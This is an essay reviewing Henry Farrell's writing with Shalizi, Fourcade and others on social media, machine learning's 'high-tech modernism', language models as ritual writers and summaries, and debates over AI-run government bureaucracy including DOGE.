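Farrell has since argued that closed communities could form without any engagement algorithm. In their 2024 article, he and Shalizi, a statistician, imagine the internet of about 2012, with search engines and user posts but no machine-learned feeds. They assume, following the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, that people reason largely to justify what they already want to believe. Every morning one dissatisfied person goes online to look for a justification:

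- With probability ρ, she joins an existing group. Bigger groups are easier to find, so her chance of joining any particular group is proportional to its size.
- With probability 1 − ρ, she finds nothing that suits her and starts a group of her own.

Eventually, the share of groups with *k* members is roughly proportional to 1/*k*^(1 + 1/ρ) when *k* is large. With a million searchers and ρ = 2/3, the value Farrell and Shalizi use in their illustration, their formula gives about 333,000 groups. Of these, 60% have a single member and about 14 have at least 1,000. If better search engines raise ρ to 0.9, there are about 100,000 groups, but about 49 of them have at least 1,000 members. Before the web, most people could join only groups near them. If the million searchers live in separate communities of 1,000, no group can have more than 1,000 members.

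The model explains why a few groups become huge, though nobody in it ever leaves a group. The claim that these groups will believe false things or shut out criticism comes from the psychological assumptions, not from the model. Farrell and Shalizi say that they have not proved search engines responsible or social media algorithms irrelevant. Replying to a critic, Nate Matias, in *Platforms, Polarization and Democracy*, Farrell (2024) says they were arguing against the claim that engagement algorithms and similar tools are to blame for everything toxic about social media. The article recommends learning from Wikipedia, whose rules force people who disagree to work out a shared text through argument.

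In January 2025 he shifted the emphasis again. Farrell (2025), in *We're getting the social media crisis wrong*, argues that false information is a lesser problem than the way social media distort people's sense of what everyone else thinks. His example is internet pornography. Most viewers pay nothing, so companies cater to the few who pay, and other viewers come to think those tastes are normal. He thinks something similar happens in politics. "This isn't brainwashing," he writes, because people can keep their own opinions and still misjudge everybody else's.

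The post also names the people in charge. Elon Musk owns X, whose algorithm favors his posts, and Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta. After Musk used X to help defeat a spending bill in Congress, he announced that the voice of the people had triumphed. Farrell replied in *Reining in Our Tech God-Emperors* that the voice was Musk's own, amplified by his platform.

Farrell asks readers to treat the 2025 argument with "appropriate skepticism." The two experiments on X do not settle it, because they mainly measured people's own opinions and feelings. To test it directly, researchers would have to change people's feeds and then ask them what they think others believe.

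These later pieces revise the 2023 view. The essay already described search and sharing tools as "perhaps just as important" as the companies' algorithms, but it still blamed islands of belief on feedback loops that served commercial goals. In the article with Shalizi, such islands can form without those goals, which weakens the case that changing the objective function would solve the problem. The 2025 post strengthens the argument about hierarchy, but the harm it describes is a distorted view of the public as a whole rather than separate islands.

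One reader of the post objected that short, anonymous messages would breed tribalism no matter who owned the site. Farrell and Shalizi had made a similar argument, and Farrell leaves open how much of the trouble comes from the owners and how much from the design.

### Objections from boyd and Janeway

boyd's view that high-tech modernism extends the old logic fits her example of shift-scheduling software, which serves the employers who buy it. Besides keeping hours short, the software often gives workers irregular shifts at little notice, which makes it hard to arrange childcare or take a second job. boyd blames the financial and political conditions that make such a design acceptable, and not the algorithm.

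Farrell and Fourcade can answer part of this, because they never claim a complete break. They write that the old and new systems come from "the same impulse to exert control," and that the new one is partly "layered over" the old. But they also claim that people have lost ways of responding, and boyd's case causes some trouble for that claim, since a worker with a bad schedule knows that it is bad and which employer is using it. The case also exposes a gap in their account of two elites, because the winner is a manager, who need not be a coder or a member of an old profession.

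One of Janeway's three further objections is that Farrell and Fourcade seem to be writing about the capitalist West, where decades of free-market policy had limited what governments could do. They have little answer to this. They say the organizations behind these algorithms are "often" market-based, which allows for state organizations, but they do not examine a country where the state is in charge.

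Janeway also finds too little about work in the essay. He argues that machine learning is automating routine tasks further up the pay scale, and that platforms use algorithms to direct part-time drivers, couriers and other gig workers whose jobs are insecure. Farrell and Fourcade mention software that hires and fires people, and say that all workers face the threat of automation, but they go no further. Janeway acknowledges the passage on hiring and asks them to expand on it, which seems fair for an essay about competition.

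Janeway's last objection is to how Farrell and Fourcade interpret people's anger at algorithmic judgments. They take it as a sign that the old moral economy is "not quite dead." He suggests that it may be the start of something new, like the "double movement" described by Karl Polanyi, a historian of market society, in which people respond to the spread of markets by organizing for protection against them. He mentions the revival of antitrust law, union organizing at Starbucks and Amazon, and the regulation of Uber and Airbnb as possible signs of this.

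The essay does not consider this possibility, but Fourcade did in 2017, when she and Healy asked whether a Polanyian countermovement was beginning. They pointed to Europe's new privacy rules and its "right to be forgotten" online. These examples support Janeway's reading, because a person who wants old information about her taken offline is not defending the authority of bureaucrats.

It is unclear whether such a movement can succeed. Janeway himself offered the idea more as a hope than a prediction: "It would at least be pretty to think so!" Fourcade and Healy (2025), in *Tales of light and darkness*, argue that opponents have trouble mobilizing because people find ranking systems hard to resist when using them, and because the systems shape behavior without first persuading anyone. The European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk AI, which suggests that a countermovement can lose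 ground even after it has won a law.

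## Language models, organizational ritual and government bureaucracy

It is less obvious how Scott's ideas apply to a language model, which writes, than to the software in the 2023 essay, which mostly sorts people. In *High Modernism made our world*, Farrell argued that an LLM simplifies the text it learned from but is not a rule "or anything like one," so it isn't techne. He didn't think it was metis either, and he left open how much tacit knowledge such models could hold.

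Fourcade and the legal scholar Jeffrey Gordon had already given part of an answer in *Learning Like a State* (2020). They recall that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus argued as late as 2005 that computers could never match human experts, because no set of rules captures what an expert learns from tens of thousands of cases. Machine learning got around this by learning from the cases themselves. Fourcade and Gordon conclude that in some fields, such as medical imaging, software can already copy tacit skills.

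But metis is often local as well as unwritten. A caseworker's knack for writing a tactful letter shows up in her letters, so a model can learn it from them. She may also know which landlords will accept a tenant on benefits, but if she has never told anyone, that knowledge won't be in any text. A model could learn it only if it were used in her office or if she were asked.

### Ritual and sincerity

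Fourcade and Farrell (2024) argue in *Large Language Models Will Upend Human Rituals*, an essay for *The Economist*, that LLMs are ideal for organizational rituals such as mandatory statements, reference letters and annual appraisals. Such writing needs little local knowledge, and nobody expects it to be very original. When the Republican National Committee asked job applicants whether the 2020 election had been stolen, it wanted a show of loyalty to Donald Trump, not an opinion about the evidence. An LLM can produce the expected phrases in many slight variations.

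In *There's a killer app for Large Language Models*, a newsletter post about the essay, Farrell (2024) explains why expected phrases are useful. The economist Thomas Schelling asked his students how they would meet someone in New York without arranging a time or place or communicating. They tended to choose Grand Central Station at midday. Other places would have worked just as well, but each student was trying to guess what the other person would guess. An answer that stands out like this is called a Schelling point. Farrell noticed that ChatGPT is very good at finding Schelling points, even for problems it is unlikely to have seen in training.

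A friend of Farrell's spent hours writing a thoughtful diversity statement for an employer, then had ChatGPT write one for comparison. The friend submitted their own statement but suspected that the employer would have preferred ChatGPT's bland one.

The essay describes two problems with using language models for organizational rituals such as performance appraisals. The first concerns sincerity, which the sociologist Erving Goffman considered a foundation of social life. An employee may accept a harsh appraisal if she thinks her manager worked hard on it, but resent the same words if she thinks he got them from ChatGPT. The second is what Fourcade and Farrell call the "decoupling" of ritual from knowledge. A manager who writes an appraisal himself has to think about what the employee did all year. If he skips that step, the company knows less about its staff, even if nobody finds out that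 he used ChatGPT.

Peer review, in which scientists judge one another's papers before publication, is the essay's most important example. Farrell's post quotes Ethan Mollick, a more optimistic writer on AI, on experiments in which 82.4% of scientists found AI reviews more useful than at least some of the human reviews they had received on a paper.

The AI had to beat only the least useful human review, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. If a paper has three human reviewers and the AI's review is as good as theirs on average, the AI is equally likely to come first, second, third or last, so it will beat at least one human 75% of the time. With four human reviewers, the figure is 80%. The result suggests that the AI reviews were roughly as useful as ordinary human ones. That is still much better than Farrell's prediction that LLMs would do "terribly" at tasks such as recognizing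 innovative work, though the survey did not test that specific task. Models have also improved greatly since 2024, especially at checking technical arguments.

The survey does not cover legitimacy. Farrell thinks scientists accept peer review because they assume the reviewer took real care, but he offers no data on what happens when they stop assuming this. If AI reviews became clearly more accurate than human ones, scientists might rely on them as they rely on a calculator, without caring whether anyone had worked hard on them. Appraisals and references seem harder to replace, because they also show that a particular person was willing to spend time on someone.

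### Language models as summaries

In *AI as Governance* (*Annual Review of Political Science*), Farrell (2025) compares LLMs and similar models with the large systems that already organize society. Both take in more information than anyone could grasp and reduce it to something people can use.

| | What it summarizes | How | What people do with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets | How goods are produced | Prices | Buy, sell and compete |
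| Bureaucracy | Knowledge about society | Categories | Make rules and decisions |
| Democracy | What citizens know and want | Forming publics, for example through opinion polls | Steer the government |
| Large AI models | Huge collections of text, images and video | Training a neural network | Reproduce and remix culture |

For example, a user can ask for the plot of *Hamlet* in the style of a chemistry textbook. The model represents both as numbers and can combine them. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) draws on the same history of information systems to argue that people are wrong to think of these models as intelligent agents.

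Farrell put a question mark over the last row of his table. He thinks large models will deserve a place beside markets and bureaucracy only if the AI companies' huge bet on them succeeds. The models also differ from the other three in that a model's summary has no force until an employer or a government agency decides to act on it. By contrast, a shopper who disagrees with a price still has to pay it, and courts enforce official categories.

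Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, restate the idea of high-tech modernism using the concept of coarse-graining, from the study of complex systems. A coarse-graining is a simplified representation that keeps some features of a complex thing and discards the rest. For example, weaker macaques signal submission to stronger ones, which gives the troop a rough ranking of who would beat whom, so no macaque has to remember every past fight. Official statistics, Chicago's wheat grades and language models are also coarse-grainings. For each one, Farrell and Shalizi ask what information it loses and which groups gain or suffer from the loss.

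They also amend the 2023 account of feedback, in which software adjusts its categories as people react. The models behind advertising and social media are cheap to retrain, so companies can change them quickly. Frontier LLMs, the largest and most capable ones, cost so much to train that companies update them infrequently, although companies can rewrite a model's hidden instructions at any time.

This matters to anyone whom a model describes wrongly. A viewer can change her recommendations by watching something else, but she can't correct an LLM's false description of her profession or her town by behaving differently. She has to wait for the next version or hope that the company steps in. The wait has become shorter, since the leading companies now release new versions every few months, and many models can look up current documents. Even so, the comparison with a self-correcting thermostat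 suits a feed much better than an LLM.

### The case for artificial bureaucrats

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) makes the most detailed case that AI could transform government. It focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks.

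Bullock and his coauthors start from Herbert Simon, a political scientist and AI pioneer, who argued that human decision-makers have "bounded rationality." An official can compare only a few options, remembers a limited amount and has little time for each case. AGI would loosen all these limits. They imagine two designs. In one, a single vast system replaces an agency and copies itself whenever it needs more capacity. In the other, AI agents fill the posts of an ordinary hierarchy and apply its rules faster and more predictably than people do. They expect the agents to pick up tacit knowledge by working alongside human officials, who would gradually become supervisors.

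Their best example is the US tax agency, which audits many people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. Black single mothers bear much of the burden. This is partly because the agency's software can open audits automatically only when a return is simple enough for its rules, which makes the poor more legible to the agency than the rich. A more capable system could overlook trivial discrepancies and also examine the complicated returns of the rich, which might correct this imbalance.

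Bullock and colleagues also describe serious dangers. Cheap monitoring could lead to perfect enforcement of laws that people have always applied with some leniency. In 2022, for instance, US regulators had Tesla recall self-driving software that rolled through stop signs at empty intersections, as human drivers regularly do. Nobody can punish an AI that makes a bad decision, and if many agencies share one model, they may all make the same mistake. The government could become despotic, or it could lose its authority if private groups adopted AI faster. Bullock and his coauthors say that without deliberate safeguards, control would naturally pass to "very few actors," which they consider incompatible with a free society.

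### Objections that better models would not remove

Farrell and Shalizi reply that this misunderstands what bureaucracies do. Agencies often have to pursue conflicting goals. In the 1930s, the Work Projects Administration had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. During the Second World War, the War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones. As the computer scientist Ben Recht puts it, "You can't optimize a trade-off." An algorithm can maximize a quantity, but somebody first has to decide how much of one goal to give up for another, just as the owner of a video feed has to decide how many minutes of viewing a dollar is worth.

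This objection holds however capable AI becomes, because it concerns what people want, not how well anyone calculates. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that agencies have "diverse and often conflicting objectives." But the objection proves less than Farrell and Shalizi suggest. Human officials can't optimize a trade-off either. They argue, compromise and settle for something acceptable, and a capable AI agent might do the same. The real difficulty is who gets to choose. Simon found that officials at every level of an organization make such choices. If AI agents replaced them, whoever instructs the agents or trains the model would choose instead.

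Another lasting objection is that officials will manipulate whatever their superiors use to judge them. Chinese leaders have rewarded provincial officials for economic growth, and the officials have doctored the figures in response. If leaders asked an LLM to assess those officials instead, the officials could fill the files it uses with flattering documents. A better model would catch more of this, but the officials would have better models too, and no model can use information that everyone has deliberately left unwritten. Farrell and Shalizi cite the political scientist Eddie Yang, who argues that repression creates the same problem for governments that want AI to predict unrest, because frightened citizens hide the behavior it would need to learn from.

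### Objections that depend on how good the models are

Farrell and Shalizi say repeatedly that statistical models do well on average at the expense of rare cases. Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims, of which 9,900 are ordinary and 100 are unusual, and it can choose between two systems:

- System A decides 95% of the ordinary claims correctly and 90% of the unusual ones, for a total of 9,405 + 90 = 9,495 correct decisions.
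- System B decides 99% of the ordinary claims correctly and 20% of the unusual ones, for a total of 9,801 + 20 = 9,821.

An office that looks only at the total will choose B, although B fails 80 of the 100 people with unusual claims. Farrell and Shalizi add that a human official who meets a strange case may rethink what the policy means, whereas software may apply its learned pattern with misplaced confidence. The political scientist Daniel Berliner sees a similar problem when agencies use AI to summarize public comments. The AI is good at finding what many people said but bad at spotting the one comment nobody expected, which may be the most valuable.

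Farrell and Shalizi expect this trade-off to persist even in an AGI descended from today's models. They may be right, but the size of the trade-off depends on how good the models are. A system that got 99.9% of ordinary claims and 98% of unusual ones right would still be more accurate on ordinary claims, but it would probably handle unusual ones better than most offices do now. An agency could also reward a system for referring unusual cases to a person.

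Two of Farrell and Shalizi's other objections have weakened or may yet weaken. They write that LLMs tend to become "hot messes" as they reason for longer, and that building larger models won't readily fix this. But by late 2026, AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so long chains of reasoning clearly can succeed. Still, a computer can test a program or check a proof, and there is no such check on whether a relief agency struck the right balance. Farrell and Shalizi also warn that an LLM may give officials different answers depending on how they word their questions. The best models still have this problem, but developers can reduce this kind of weakness.

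The paper sees several uses for LLMs in government. Branches of the US military have such different jargon that the Pentagon runs a program to agree on terms, and the paper says LLMs are extremely well suited to translating between the branches. LLMs could also combine records scattered across many offices. They could even serve as "ideological oracles," extending the ritual use to official doctrine. An official in the Chinese ball-bearing industry might ask one how the Communist Party's economic strategy applies to him, even if no leader had ever considered his case. Such answers would help officials act in concert, but they might also hide facts that don't fit the doctrine.

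### DOGE and the question of whom officials serve

Farrell and Shalizi argue that mistaken ideas about AGI have already done damage by helping to inspire DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project led by Elon Musk. Soon after the 2024 election, one of them asked someone close to the project whether firing large numbers of experts might endanger national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, since AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway.

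They also quote public writing by Samuel Hammond and Dean Ball. Hammond, one of Bullock's coauthors, published a post in January 2025 called "DOGEmaxing" that favored allowing "software to eat the state." Ball, later the main drafter of the administration's AI Action Plan, predicted that executives would soon be able to say "jump" to millions of AI agents at once. He noted that this fit the Republican theory that the president has complete control of the executive branch.

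This evidence shows that people in and around the administration held such ideas. It doesn't show how many jobs would have survived without those ideas, and Farrell and Shalizi say that the cuts had many overlapping causes. Not everyone who wrote about AGI in government wanted to rush. In *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, a short article about the joint paper, Bullock mentioned Musk's efforts and warned that moving too fast with too few safeguards could enable AI surveillance.

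Farrell (2026), in *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, adds that DOGE and more conventional reformers disagree about whom officials should answer to. He writes that DOGE wants officials to carry out the wishes of the people at the top, and sees AI as a way to remove those who resist. He points out that the same tools would serve the Chinese Communist Party equally well. The other reformers want to free officials from pointless rules so that they can respond to the public and to problems they see for themselves. Farrell admits that these reformers have a vaguer idea of what AI is for.

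In 2020, Fourcade and Gordon described what officials lose when software directs them. Drawing on Virginia Eubanks's research on automated services for the poor, they portray a caseworker who doubts her own judgment whenever the computer disagrees with it, though some of her colleagues find ways to work around the system. Citizens also lose two reasons to trust an official's decision, which were that she was trained for the job and that they could ask her afterward to explain herself. Fourcade and Gordon propose that the people a government measures should help decide what it measures and why, which they call "seeing like a citizen."

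In 2026, Farrell and Shalizi made the "hesitant bet" that a bureaucracy full of LLMs will be harder to control than its supporters hope or its critics fear, because nobody can tell exactly what information the models filter out. This may frustrate a would-be autocrat, but it also means that a citizen whose claim is rejected can't tell what the model filtered out.

Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* (2026), a response to the paper, agrees with most of it but objects that Farrell and Shalizi never explain why so many people in the technology industry believe in a coming "Singularity," when machines will surpass and perhaps replace us. The novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularized the idea in 1993, described four ways it might happen, two of which involved enhancing human beings. Compact gives a Marxist explanation for why only the version with superhuman computers caught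 on. Under capitalism, it argues, people come to see the products of their own work as independent forces that rule them.

The complaint is fair, since the paper mentions only "complicated social and cultural reasons." But computers have improved far faster than any method of enhancing people, which is a simpler explanation than Compact's. Farrell and Shalizi admit to a different weakness. They write that comparing their approach with AGI forecasts would "load the dice heavily in our favor," because a complicated description is more likely to be accurate than a simple argument, though often much less useful.
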